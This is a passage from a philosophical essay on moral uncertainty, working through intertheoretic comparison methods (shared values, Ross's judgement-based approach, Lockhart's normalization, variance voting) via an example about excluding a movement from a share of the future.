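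This method works only if happiness has the same value on both theories, and Tarsney accepts that this condition can fail. Clara might believe that if only pleasure is good, its value is an objective fact, but that if beauty is good too, value is just a matter of what people happen to care about. She would then have no obvious reason to think that pleasure is equally good in both cases. The movement's doctrine could raise a similar difficulty if its followers think happiness is good because it is a sign of willing service. They would value happiness, but perhaps not to the same degree or for the same reasons as other people.

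The reasons behind a theory can also help to settle its scale. A sufficientarian theory might give double weight to the interests of people below some threshold of wellbeing. As with prioritarianism, this could mean either that the badly off count for more than they do on utilitarianism or that the better off count for less. Tarsney suggests that the answer depends on why the theory has these weights. The badly off count for more if the reason is that fairness is an additional value, while the better off count for less if the reason is that people who have enough can no longer demand equal concern from others. In *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), Tarsney makes this the basis of a general account in which the claims that explain a theory's values help to determine how it compares with other theories.

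Sometimes the double weight is a basic fact of the theory, with no such explanation. Tarsney thinks a rough comparison may still be possible in that case, with the badly off counting for between one and two times as much as they do on utilitarianism. Suppose L is utilitarianism, A is the sufficientarian theory, and R is 2 at the lower end of this range. R is then 1 at the upper end, so the threshold lies between 0.50 and 0.667. People with a credence of 0.8 in A could exclude the movement without knowing the exact rate.

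Theories can also share a principle about risk. Tarsney imagines David, who believes in absolute prohibitions and thinks that a prohibition applies whenever its conditions are more likely than not to hold. David can use this rule when he is unsure which prohibitions exist, as well as when he is unsure of the facts. Suppose that A absolutely forbids admitting a movement whose servants can never leave. Someone who is 60 percent confident in A and, independently, 80 percent confident that the servants could never leave has a credence of 0.48 that the prohibition applies, so under David's rule it doesn't bind them. If L absolutely forbids excluding the movement, and all the theories they take seriously share David's rule, the threshold is one half, even though R would be infinity divided by infinity. But this result depends mostly on David's rule, which Tarsney says is open to serious objections.

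### Bridges between theories

Two theories with no value in common may still be comparable through a third. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure is the only good, achievement is the only good, or both are good. He is sure how pleasure and achievement would weigh against each other if both were good, so he can use that weighting to compare the pleasure-only theory with the achievement-only theory. Beth is equally unsure what is good, but she is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both were good. It would be strange for her to compare the two single-value theories precisely.

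Bridges can lead to contradictions. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on one theory, and a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on a second, but a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on a third. Someone who holds each value constant across all three theories can trade one unit of pleasure for one of knowledge, then one of beauty, then two of pleasure. Tarsney responds that people should hold a value constant only if other things are equal, and that someone with these credences needs a further belief to explain why, say, pleasure is worth more on one of the theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that people need any such belief.

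They are right that Tarsney hasn't shown the sceptic what makes a comparison true. But people who believe that happiness is equally good on A and L can still use that belief if it is justified. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, argues that whether it is justified depends on where their uncertainty comes from.

Aboodi describes two people who are unsure whether to eat fish. One of them, Inti, has the intuition that animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns, but she suspects that this is a prejudice. She first assumes that the intuition is sound, and gives eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1. Then she assumes that it is a prejudice and, using the same unit, gives eating a value of −6. Avoiding is still −1, because going without the fish is equally frustrating either way. Wrongly avoiding the fish therefore loses 2 units of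 value, and wrongly eating it loses 5. The equivalent of R is 0.4, and Inti should avoid the fish if her credence that the intuition is a prejudice is above 0.286. Her credence is one half, so she should avoid it.

Extani, by contrast, is unsure whether to trust W. D. Ross (an earlier philosopher, not Jacob Ross) or Peter Singer. Even if he found a function in each philosopher's writings that gave a value to every option, he would have no reason to assume that the two functions used the same unit. Aboodi points out that Inti's comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses herself, from the same unit. Aboodi is replying to Jennifer Carr, who had proposed that people assign credences directly to the values of options rather than to theories. Extani's case suggests that this would not remove the difficulty.

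Someone who feels torn about servitude is like Inti, and may be able to judge how much worse it would be to wrongly admit the movement than to wrongly exclude it. Someone who finds the movement's doctrine alien, but gives it a 5 percent credence because many thoughtful people believe it, is like Extani. Respect for other people's judgement can justify a credence in their theory without providing an exchange rate.

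### Near and remote value systems

The content of A and L provides a ratio most easily when they differ only in how they classify the movement. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures. The natural view is that saving a human is worth the same on both, and the second theory includes more beings. A and L could differ in a similar way if L is a tolerant morality. On both theories, it might be three times as bad to exclude a clearly deserving claimant as to admit a clearly abhorrent one. If the theories differ only about which kind of claimant the movement is, R is 3 and the threshold is 0.75. People would still have to decide how bad the two errors are, but they could do so within a single outlook, as a juror does when weighing a wrongful conviction against a wrongful acquittal.

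If L is instead the movement's own doctrine, the ratio depends on how much of that doctrine other people share. A movement that values happiness, friendship and knowledge in the usual way, but adds one repugnant aim, may be comparable through the values it shares. This would not work for a movement that wanted to fill the galaxy with a certain geometric pattern and gave no weight to anyone's experiences. Theory A gives the pattern no value and the movement's doctrine gives happiness none, so they have no shared value to match. A bridge between them would require some credence in a theory that values both the pattern and happiness, and a rate for trading one for the other. Most people have probably never considered such a theory, and any rate they chose would be close to a guess.

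Remote value systems like this are likely candidates for exclusion. A single repugnant aim can make a familiar outlook abhorrent, as with the servant caste, but in general, the fewer of our values a movement shares, the more likely its plans are to destroy things we care about. There therefore tends to be too little shared content to set a cost ratio in the cases where people most need one.

When shared content isn't enough to compare every theory, Tarsney suggests grouping theories that are comparable with one another into "comparability classes". People could weigh stakes within each class and use another procedure between classes, such as following the class they find most likely. Suppose they have a credence of 0.55 in theories on which the pattern-makers are abhorrent, 0.35 in tolerant theories on which the pattern-makers are mistaken but entitled to a share, and 0.10 in the pattern-makers'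 doctrine. If the first two groups form one class, that class has 90 percent of their credence, so they follow it. Within it, their credence that the pattern-makers are abhorrent is 0.55/0.90 ≈ 0.61. This is below the threshold of 0.75 for an R of 3, so they should admit the pattern-makers.

This result doesn't depend on how much value the doctrine itself gives to a galaxy full of patterns, so its followers gain nothing by exaggerating that value. It also means that a remote value system gets a share only if some less remote theory supports giving it one.

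### Working backwards from a judgement

The second kind of answer, which MacAskill and colleagues also attribute to Jacob Ross, starts from judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty. If people know what they should do when uncertain between A and L, they can infer how the two theories' stakes compare. The theories don't need to share any content, so this approach applies even to remote value systems.

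If the people dividing the future, after careful thought, find exclusion and inclusion equally reasonable at a credence of exactly 0.8 in A, the expected costs are equal. Then 0.8 times the cost of wrongful inclusion equals 0.2 times the cost of wrongful exclusion, so R is 4. A less precise judgement gives only a limit. If they are confident only that they should exclude the movement at a credence of 0.7, R can be no higher than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

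Stefan Riedener has axiomatized this idea. Existing theorems derive a person's utilities from their preferences between gambles, and Greaves and Ord describe Riedener's result as a counterpart for uncertainty about what is good. If a person's preferences are consistent in the required way, and follow each theory when the person is certain of it, they reveal an exchange rate between the theories.

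MacAskill and colleagues object that Ross's approach reverses the order of explanation. They describe Kate, who has 80 percent credence in common-sense views about spending her money and 20 percent in Singer's view that she must give much of it to the very poor. It seems that she should donate, but it seems so because we already think much more is at stake if Singer is right. Tarsney similarly complains that Ross's approach does not explain why the comparison holds.

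This objection is serious for exclusion. The cost ratio was meant to tell people how confident they need to be. If they get an R of 4 from their judgement that 0.8 is the right threshold, they can't use the 4 to justify the 0.8. If a movement asked why it had lost its share, they could tell it only that they had thought 0.8 was high enough.

The ratio is more useful if it comes from a different decision. Before dividing the future, the same people might have to decide whether the movement may run a school. Suppose they would be undecided if their credence in A were 0.9, which means that wrongly refusing the school is nine times as bad as wrongly allowing it. Suppose also that, on A, allowing the school is a thousandth as bad as giving the movement a share of the future, and that, on L, refusing the school is a hundredth as bad as excluding the movement from the future. R for the larger decision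 is then 9 × 100/1,000 = 0.9, and the threshold is 0.47. This figure isn't circular, because it comes from a judgement about the school. If they would also wait for a credence of 0.9 before excluding the movement from the future, their preferences are inconsistent, and they will have to revise one of the two judgements or their view of how the stakes compare within A or L.

People may not trust their judgement about the school, either. They may hesitate at 0.9 because refusing a school feels harsh, not because of how the stakes compare on the two theories. Two groups could also have consistent preferences and still disagree. Greaves and Ord discuss a subjectivist view on which everyone must settle on some standard for comparing theories, but a wide range of standards is permissible. On that view, two groups could have the same credences and the same understanding of A and L, yet one could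 exclude the movement at 0.6 and the other admit it at 0.9 without either making a mistake.

Riedener's constructivism allows for more guidance. On this view, there are no facts about intertheoretic comparisons apart from facts about people who are morally uncertain. A comparison holds because someone deliberating ideally about what to do, according to certain norms for forming beliefs, would arrive at it. This view needs no mysterious scale on which all theories have a place, and it lets people criticise an exchange rate that results from careless thinking or prejudice. But if one of the norms is to change one's existing moral beliefs as little as possible, the movement's followers and their judges could both deliberate perfectly and still reach different values of R.

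Measuring stakes by blame does not clearly avoid the circle. MacAskill and colleagues think the best version of Sepielli's idea about blame would use how much blame is fitting for an act, rather than how much anyone would actually blame. But then we need to know what it means for one act to be exactly four times as blameworthy as another. We could try to measure this with gambles on which theory is true, but they argue that the objective chance of a moral theory being true can only be 0 or 1. If we used credences instead, we would again be relying on judgements about what to do under uncertainty.

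### When the exchange rate is itself uncertain

Perhaps there is a true exchange rate and people just don't know what it is, as MacAskill and colleagues believe. They think two theories can rank every option and gamble the same way and still differ in how much is at stake. In their example, Sophie used to think that her family and friends mattered more than strangers, and now thinks that everyone matters equally. She might have concluded that her relationships add no value, or that she has such a relationship with everybody. Both conclusions lead to the same ranking, but everyone's wellbeing matters more on the second, which they call an amplified version of the first. They think someone unsure how utilitarianism compares with prioritarianism should divide their credence among differently amplified versions of prioritarianism.

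Dividing credence in this way does not fix R, because the result depends on which theory's unit people use. Suppose they give equal credence to R being 10 and R being 0.1. If they measure everything in A's unit, wrongful inclusion costs 1 and wrongful exclusion costs either 10 or 0.1, which averages 5.05, so R is 5.05 and the threshold is 0.83. If they measure everything in L's unit, wrongful exclusion costs 1 and wrongful inclusion costs either 0.1 or 10, which also averages 5.05, so R is 1/5.05, or about 0.2, and the threshold is 0.17. With a credence of one half in A, they should include the movement on the first calculation and exclude it on the second.

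This resembles the two-envelopes problem. You are holding one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain double or half what you have, which averages 1.25 times as much, so apparently you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back.

In the exclusion case, beliefs about R alone are not enough to settle the decision. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires the average loss on L and the average loss on A, and the relevant R is the first divided by the second. In each row below, R is equally likely to be 10 or 0.1.

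| Loss on A | Loss on L | R from the average losses | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 1 | 10 or 0.1 | 5.05 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 or 10 | 1 or 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1 or 10 | 10 or 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The first row fits people who know how bad it would be to admit an abhorrent movement and are unsure only how much a deserving one would lose. The second fits people with the opposite uncertainty. The geometric mean of 10 and 0.1 gives an R of 1 whichever unit they use, but expected choiceworthiness gives no reason to prefer that mean when either row is correct.

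If all theories sit on one universal scale, as MacAskill and colleagues believe, there is a fact about which row is right, and people can have credences about the losses themselves. But even a small credence in an extreme version of a theory can greatly change its average loss. Greaves and Ord mention "hysterical" versions of a theory, on which everything matters a million times more than on the natural version. A credence of one in a thousand in such a version of L, given that some version of L is true, would multiply L's average loss by about a thousand. They recommend a very low credence in hysterical theories, which seems reasonable, but here the credence would have to be well below one in a million to have little effect on R.

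Without a universal scale, somebody has to choose which unit to hold fixed. Researchers have discussed this problem most in work on moral weights, which are estimates of how much animals matter compared with humans. *the moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* describes a choice between helping a human and helping some elephants, in which each option appears to be worth 1.25 times the other. It reports that Brian Tomasik thinks the original puzzle about money has a solution but the moral version doesn't, because it averages across different normative theories.

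*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* offers a more hopeful answer. It begins with a problem Holden Karnofsky raised in 2018 about dividing charitable funds between humans and chickens. Someone might think chickens are equally likely to matter 1 percent as much as humans or not at all. If we fix the value of a human, a chicken is worth 0.5 percent of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. If we instead fix the value of a chicken, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so humans take priority.

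The essay argues for holding the human value fixed. We know from our own experience how bad pain is, and we are asking how far chickens have something similar, so the uncertainty is largely factual. Someone who valued water and then learned that ice is also water would conclude that the world contained more of what they valued, and would have no reason to value liquid water less.

For A and L, this works only if both theories are about something that people know directly. According to the essay itself, the argument is less convincing for disagreements such as the one between total utilitarianism and views that give no value to creating new people, because the two sides may base value on different things. The pattern-makers' doctrine would be an even harder case.

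People could nevertheless hold their own unit fixed, on the grounds that it is the only one they understand. If A is closest to their own values, they would get an R of 5.05, the result more favourable to the movement. Measured in A's unit, L's loss might be ten times as large or a tenth as large, and the first possibility raises the average far more than the second lowers it. For the same reason, the essay notes, fixing the human value tends to favour animals. Adopting the movement's unit looks generous but lowers the threshold to 0.17, so it would better suit anyone looking for an excuse to exclude the movement.

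*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* also recognises that people may understand several things directly but be unsure how they compare. A certain pain might matter twice as much as a certain frustrated wish, or half as much, so the puzzle arises even within a single human life. The essay proposes doing the whole calculation separately for each possible unit. If we apply this to A and L, both calculations favour inclusion when the credence in A is below 0.17, and both favour exclusion when it is above 0.83. Between those values they disagree, and the essay suggests combining such results by a method that doesn't compare values across theories, such as a moral parliament.

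## What ratio results from normalizing within the exclusion decision alone?

Even if two theories share no value and people distrust their own judgements about what to do when torn between them, they can still compare how widely each theory's numbers spread over the options. Normalization rescales the theories so that some measure of this spread, such as the distance from best to worst, is the same for all of them. The exchange rate follows from the rescaling. Narrow normalization uses only the options in the decision at hand, so to find R, people would need to know only how good each option for dealing with the movement is on A and on L.

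Ted Lockhart proposed the best-known version in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), under the name "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". In any decision, the best option on one theory counts as exactly as good as the best option on every other, and the worst counts as exactly as bad as the worst. (If all the options are equally good on some theory, they all count as best.)

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the principle with three options and two theories, each with 50 percent credence. The options are worth 10, 9 and 0 on the first theory and 0, 90 and 100 on the second. Without normalization, their average values are 5, 49.5 and 50, so the third option ranks highest. But the second theory's unit is arbitrary, and Lockhart's principle rescales its values to 0, 9 and 10. The averages then become 5, 9 and 5, so the second option ranks highest. If the three options were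 to exclude the movement, give it a supervised share and give it a full share, people should choose the supervised share.

Lockhart defended the principle as a fair way for moral theories to compete, similar to an election that counts every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. Andrew Sepielli objected that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that if little is at stake according to a theory, we should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli when the aim is to measure how theories really compare, but they think fairness matters when there is no fact about how the theories compare and people have to decide anyway.

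### With two options, R is always 1

In the running example, each theory gives its better option 10 and its worse option 0. Lockhart's principle rescales these to 1 and 0. Each error is then a loss of 1, so R is 1 and the threshold is 0.50. Different starting numbers would give the same result. If L's were 0 and 1,000, dividing by their range would again give 0 and 1.

Changing the measure of spread doesn't change R. If the two options differ by d on some theory, the range is d. The mean lies halfway between the options, so each is d/2 away from it, which makes the variance d²/4 and the standard deviation d/2. Dividing the difference d by the range gives 1, and dividing it by the standard deviation gives 2. Either way, the result is the same for A and L, however large d is on each theory, so R is 1.

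Gustafsson notes that normalizing by range and by variance are equivalent when there are two options. An appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* extends the point to every narrow method of this kind. With two options, rescaling preserves only which option is better according to each theory. People therefore choose the option that is better according to theories with more total credence, as they would under the Borda rule.

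This method therefore can't produce a ten-to-one presumption against exclusion, and people can't build one in beforehand. If they multiply L's numbers by ten because they think wrongful exclusion is so serious, the rescaling divides them by ten. The rescaling would also erase a ratio that both theories support, such as the R of 3 that A and L might share as versions of one liberal outlook. MacAskill and colleagues avoid that result by normalizing only theories that are otherwise incomparable.

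Factual evidence about the movement can lose its effect in the same way. Suppose that, on A, including the movement is a loss of 10 if its servants can never leave and a gain of 1 if they can. People are at first certain that the servants can never leave, and then new evidence lowers their credence in this to 20 percent. The expected loss on A falls from 10 to 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. At any fixed exchange rate, R would rise more than eightfold. But if people average over the facts and then normalize, they rescale the 1.2 to one unit, and the threshold stays at one half.

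### Do the stakes differ between decisions?

In a 2006 review of Lockhart's book, Sepielli objected that the principle treats theories equally even when more is at stake according to one than another. *Statistical normalization methods* gives the example of deciding whether to lie, which may matter little under utilitarianism but a great deal under Kant's ethics. No narrow method can represent this difference.

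The stakes for the school in the previous section were a thousandth of those for the future according to A, and a hundredth according to L. At any fixed exchange rate, R for the school must therefore be ten times R for the future. Narrow normalization gives an R of 1 for both, so it also implies two exchange rates between the same two theories, differing by a factor of ten. Sepielli also raised this kind of inconsistency against Lockhart.

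MacAskill and colleagues reply that they are not trying to describe how theories compare. If A and L are incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake in a decision, and a procedure that doesn't describe the stakes can't describe them inconsistently.

This answers the charge of inconsistency but not the whole complaint. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that stakes can differ between theories in a way that needs no exchange rate. A choice can be more important relative to a typical choice on one theory than on another. The share of the future matters a thousand times as much as the school on A, but only a hundred times as much on L. Each ratio is a fact about a single theory, and narrow normalization ignores both ratios when there are two options.

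### Adding an option nobody wants

Now suppose people add a third option to the list, open conflict with the movement, which is the worst option on both theories.

| | Exclude | Include | Open conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 10 | 0 | −90 |
| Theory L | 0 | 10 | −5 |

The range on A is now 10 − (−90) = 100, and on L it is 10 − (−5) = 15. After rescaling, the difference between excluding and including is 10/100 = 0.1 on A and 10/15 = 0.667 on L. R is 0.667/0.1, or about 6.7, and the threshold is 0.87.

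Normalizing by variance gives a similar answer. The mean on A is −26.7, and the three options lie 36.7 above, 26.7 above and 63.3 below it. The average squared distance is about 2,022, so the standard deviation is 45.0. On L, the mean is 1.7, the average squared distance is 38.9 and the standard deviation is 6.24. Since the difference between excluding and including is 10 on both theories, R is 45.0/6.24, or about 7.2, and the threshold is 0.88.

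Adding open conflict as a third option doesn't change the value of excluding or including the movement. But it means that someone with a credence of 0.8 in A should now include the movement instead of excluding it, even though open conflict could never be the best option.

The threshold rises because conflict is much worse on A than on L. On A, the drop from inclusion to conflict is nine times the difference between excluding and including, so fitting conflict into the same range as L's worst option pushes A's other values close together. On L, conflict is only slightly worse than exclusion, so the values are compressed much less. If conflict were worth −990 on A, R would be 67 and the threshold 0.985. If the values for conflict were swapped, to −5 on A and −90 on L, R would be 0.15 and the threshold 0.13.

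A defender of the method could say that this is the sensitivity to stakes that was missing with two options. Compared with a war, the choice between excluding and including really is minor on A. But war was just as terrible on A before anyone listed it as an option, and that doesn't give us a reason to think wrongful inclusion is less bad. The result also rewards the wrong behaviour, because the movement could raise the threshold for its own exclusion from 0.50 to 0.87 by arming itself and so making open conflict a real possibility.

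### Measuring spread over the serious options

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same problem in grant-making. In their example, Abdullah is choosing among four applications and is unsure whether all sentient creatures have moral status or only humans do.

| | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
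| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine project isn't a serious contender, and they think Abdullah should choose among the other three applications as if nobody had submitted it. Normalizing by range makes the choice depend on it. Suppose the two theories have equal credence. With only the other three applications, both theories have a range of 10. On a scale from 0 to 1, disease eradication averages 0.70 and the other two average 0.50, so eradication wins. Adding the migraine project, which would experiment on rats, increases the all-species theory's range to 70 and shrinks the normalized differences among the other three on that theory. Cash transfers now average 0.929 and eradication 0.914, so the money goes to cash transfers.

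Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring spread only along the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no alternative is better on one theory and at least as good on every other. This removes the migraine project, which is worse than cash transfers on both theories, and open conflict, which is worse than exclusion on both A and L. Excluding and including stay on the frontier, since each is the best option on one theory. The spread then covers only these two options, so R returns to 1 and the threshold returns to 0.50.

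This repair removes options that are bad on every theory, but an extreme option can still stay on the frontier if it is slightly better than the alternatives on one theory. Suppose people could also disband the movement by force, which is worth 11 on A and −90 on L. No other option is as good on A, so this one stays on the frontier. The ranges are now 11 on A and 100 on L, so R is 0.11 and the threshold is 0.10. If the extra option is instead to hand the movement the entire future, worth 11 on L and −90 on A, R is 9.1 and the threshold is 0.90. With both options on the list, the ranges are equal and R is 1 again. Someone whose credence in A is 0.6 would choose neither extreme option in any of these cases, but whether the movement gets a share depends on which of them are on the list.

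R can therefore come close to 10, but only when the list includes an option that hardly anybody would choose. As with the Borda rule, whoever writes the list has a lot of control over the threshold.

### Choices that go in a circle

*Statistical normalization methods* proves that every narrow method can lead to cyclical choices when people compare options two at a time. The proof uses three theories, and the same structure can arise if people can also give the movement a supervised share.

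| | Exclude | Supervised share | Full share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant theory (credence 0.4) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory on which supervising makes people accomplices (0.3) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Theory on which supervision makes the movement acceptable (0.3) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Theories with 0.7 of the credence favour supervising the movement over excluding it. Theories with 0.7 also favour giving it a full share over a supervised one, but theories with 0.6 favour excluding it over giving it a full share, so the preferences form a cycle.

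When all three options are available, every theory has the same spread, and the expected values are 0.9 for exclusion, 1.0 for a supervised share and 1.1 for a full share. The movement therefore gets a full share. If supervision then turns out to be impossible, only exclusion and a full share remain, and people should exclude the movement, even though they weren't going to choose supervision anyway.

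*Statistical normalization methods* treats cycles as a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to normalize over all the options a person might ever face. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version for two reasons. First, it gives them a principled way to stop a tiny credence in a theory with incomparable values from leaving the options unranked. Second, people can use it, because they can roughly work out how the available options compare, while hardly anyone could say where excluding the movement ranks among all conceivable acts.

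MacAskill and colleagues also doubt the usual argument against cycles, that somebody could exploit a person who has them. Such a person might pay a little to move from exclusion to supervision, a little more to move to a full share, and more again to return to exclusion. They cite work by Arif Ahmed arguing that people with cyclical preferences can avoid being exploited this way. Gustafsson thinks that even minimal reasoning backwards from the last choice defeats Ahmed's argument. He also objects that narrow methods can commit people to plans that are worse than an alternative on every theory they take seriously. Even if nobody can exploit the cycle, it is hard to see how people could explain to the movement that it lost a full share because supervision proved impossible.

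### How to count options, and which statistic to use

Variance also depends on how finely people divide the options. If they replace open conflict with two entries, a blockade and an invasion, each worth −90 on A and −5 on L, R rises from 7.2 to 7.8. If they instead list inclusion twice, under two charters that are equally good on both theories, R falls to 6.3. Repeated values don't change the range, so Lockhart's principle gives 6.7 in all three cases.

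MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a weight, which its parts share when people split the option. A blockade and an invasion would share the weight of open conflict, and R would stay at 7.2. But Gustafsson points out that this doesn't help when people add a new option that happens to have the same value as an existing one on every theory. The new option has its own weight, so the variance can change. Gustafsson also agrees with Marcus Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and colleagues don't justify the weights, and add them only because the method needs them.

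Finally, people have to choose a statistic. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), Sepielli called Lockhart's principle arbitrary, and asked why we should equalize the distance from worst to best and not, say, the distance from the mean to the best. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint in 1970 about comparing people's utilities. Sen's example of an equally fair-looking rule amounts to equalizing the distance from the worst option to the mean, as long as everyone faces the same number of options. Neither was recommending the alternative. With open conflict on the list, the four statistics give these results:

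| Quantity made equal | On A | On L | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus mean | 36.7 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| Best minus worst | 100 | 15 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| Standard deviation | 45.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 0.88 |
| Mean minus worst | 63.3 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.90 |

Someone with a credence of 0.85 in A should exclude the movement on the first row and include it on the other three. MacAskill and colleagues think the charge of arbitrariness can be answered, because they believe variance is the statistic that gives theories equal influence. If they are right, R is 7.2 in this example, but it is still 1 whenever excluding and including are the only options.

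## Does variance voting across all decisions supply the ratio?

Narrow normalization gives an R of 1 whenever excluding and including are the only options, because it measures the spread of a theory's values over only those two options. The broad version of variance voting measures the spread over every option people might ever face, so it can reflect how much excluding the movement matters by each theory's own standards.

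The calculation starts with the mean and standard deviation of each theory's choiceworthiness over all possible options. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, people subtract the mean from each option's value, divide by the standard deviation, and then maximize expected choiceworthiness using the results. Statisticians call these results z-scores and use them to compare quantities that have no common unit. The means cancel when we compare two options, so the cost ratio is

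R = (L's loss from wrongful exclusion ÷ L's standard deviation) / (A's loss from wrongful inclusion ÷ A's standard deviation).

If wrongful exclusion is a loss of two standard deviations on L, and wrongful inclusion is a loss of half a standard deviation on A, then R is 4 and the threshold is 0.80. As with narrow normalization, the choice of unit doesn't matter, because multiplying all of L's values by 100 also multiplies L's standard deviation by 100.

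There are infinitely many possible options, so people can't take an ordinary average over them, and each option needs a weight. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* takes the weights from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the credences about possible options that the person has before learning anything. These weights never change, so neither does the exchange rate between A and L.

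### What a fixed exchange rate achieves

The movement's share of the future matters a thousand times as much as its school on A, but only a hundred times as much on L. Dividing by a fixed standard deviation preserves both ratios, so if R is 5.1 for the share, it is 51 for the school, and the thresholds are 0.84 and 0.98 respectively.

A fixed rate also avoids a defect that Gustafsson found in narrow methods. Suppose people have a credence of 0.5 in each of A and L, and an inquiry will soon raise one of these credences to 0.6. They will then choose between a bold policy, worth 5 on the theory whose credence rises and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. With two options, narrow methods pick the one that is better on the more credible theory, so people will choose the bold policy whichever credence rises. If A is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the credence in A will rise, so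 the expected value of this plan on A is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry it is also 3.4 on L, whereas always compromising would give 4 on both.

No fixed exchange rate leads to this plan. After an inquiry that favours A, the bold policy wins only if a unit of L is worth less than half a unit of A. After one that favours L, it wins only if a unit of L is worth more than two units of A. These conditions can't both hold at a fixed rate. Gustafsson points out that even an arbitrary exchange rate gives this protection as long as people stick to it.

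### Equal say and fanaticism

The case for equalizing variance in particular rests on a principle of equal say, which is that two theories should have the same influence over people's decisions if people have the same credence in both. The aim is a neutral method that doesn't regularly recommend acts that are terrible according to a theory people are very confident in, whichever theory that is.

Equal say is partly a response to fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence controls decisions because it assigns them enormous stakes. *Statistical normalization methods* describes someone who is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001 percent credence, or one in a million, in a near-absolutist view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If a life has the same value on both theories, the expected cost of a lie is about 10^94 lives, and this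 person shouldn't lie even to save billions. A movement could avoid exclusion in the same way if its doctrine made its future societies worth 10^100 lives and people gave that doctrine one-in-a-million credence.

Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, considered accepting such conclusions or denying that a reasonable person would have more than an infinitesimal credence in a fanatical theory. MacAskill and colleagues think such a low credence is overconfident, since people could imagine evidence that would change their minds. They note that fanaticism also arises when only the facts are uncertain. For example, a tiny chance that churchgoing leads to an infinitely good heaven would dominate ordinary decisions. They expect the best solution to that problem to work for moral theories as well. Equal say offers a more direct remedy, because a theory that assigns enormous stakes to most decisions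 also has an enormous standard deviation.

Lockhart defended equalizing the range on similar grounds of fairness, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that range fails the test even when measured over all possible options. In their example, Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory and 99 percent in a bounded utilitarianism, on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Equalizing the ranges makes a lie as bad, on absolutism, as forcing ten billion people into agony is on utilitarianism. Sophie therefore may not lie, and the same would hold if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 percent.

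The range depends only on the two extremes, which is a problem because it ignores the options in between. Absolutism puts almost every option into one of two widely separated groups, whereas bounded utilitarianism puts almost every option near the middle. Equalizing variance takes the options in the middle into account, so it reduces absolutism's influence.

How much this helps Sophie depends on the weights. Suppose that saving her family is worth 4 units on utilitarianism, that the limits are 10 billion units above and below zero, and that absolutism forbids half of all options, the assumption most favourable to lying. On absolutism, a lie is then two standard deviations worse than a permitted option. If Sophie has 1 percent credence in absolutism, she should lie only if utilitarianism's standard deviation is below about 198 units. This requires the options at the limits to have a combined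 weight below about one in 2.5 quadrillion. If their weight is higher, under variance voting she should also let her family die.

Sepielli's objection to Lockhart, that nobody can be unfair to a theory, also applies to giving theories equal say. MacAskill and colleagues reply that there is no fact about which of two theories has more at stake. If they are right, neither equal nor unequal say would override such a fact. Their reply therefore shows that people may give A and L equal say, but not why they should.

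The movement's followers are people and can be treated unfairly. But on the tolerant version of L, the injustice of denying them a share is already the cost of wrongful exclusion, so giving L more influence for their sake would count that injustice twice.

### Two arguments for variance

Some measures of spread treat even mirror-image theories unequally. Suppose one theory values nine options at 0 and one at −100, and another values nine at 0 and one at 100. The distance from the mean to the best option is 10 on the first theory and 90 on the second. Equalizing that distance would multiply the first theory's values by nine relative to the second's. Equalizing the distance from the worst option to the mean would do the reverse. Variance and range both treat the two theories alike.

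*Statistical normalization methods* gives two more formal arguments for variance. The first is that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on any decision, so we might measure a theory's influence by how far its values are from complete equality. With two options, we can plot a theory as a point on a graph, with the value of one option on the horizontal axis and the value of the other on the vertical. Points on the diagonal represent complete equality. A theory with values of −4 and 1 is five times as far from the diagonal as one with values of 3 and 4, because its gap is five times as large. To give the two theories equal say, we rescale them so that they are the same distance from the diagonal.

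With more options, the graph has more dimensions, but the idea is the same. For a given number of options, straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance. Measuring distance by adding up the gaps along each dimension would instead equalize the average distance from the median, and using only the largest gap would equalize the range. The paper acknowledges that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice, although it has the advantage of treating all directions alike.

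The second argument uses the idea of voting power, which is a voter's chance of deciding an election when we know nothing about how others will vote. If we know nothing about how people's credence is divided among theories and add a little credence to one theory, the chance that this reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory. If giving theories equal say means giving them an equal chance of changing the decision, people should equalize the average gap between pairs of options across theories.

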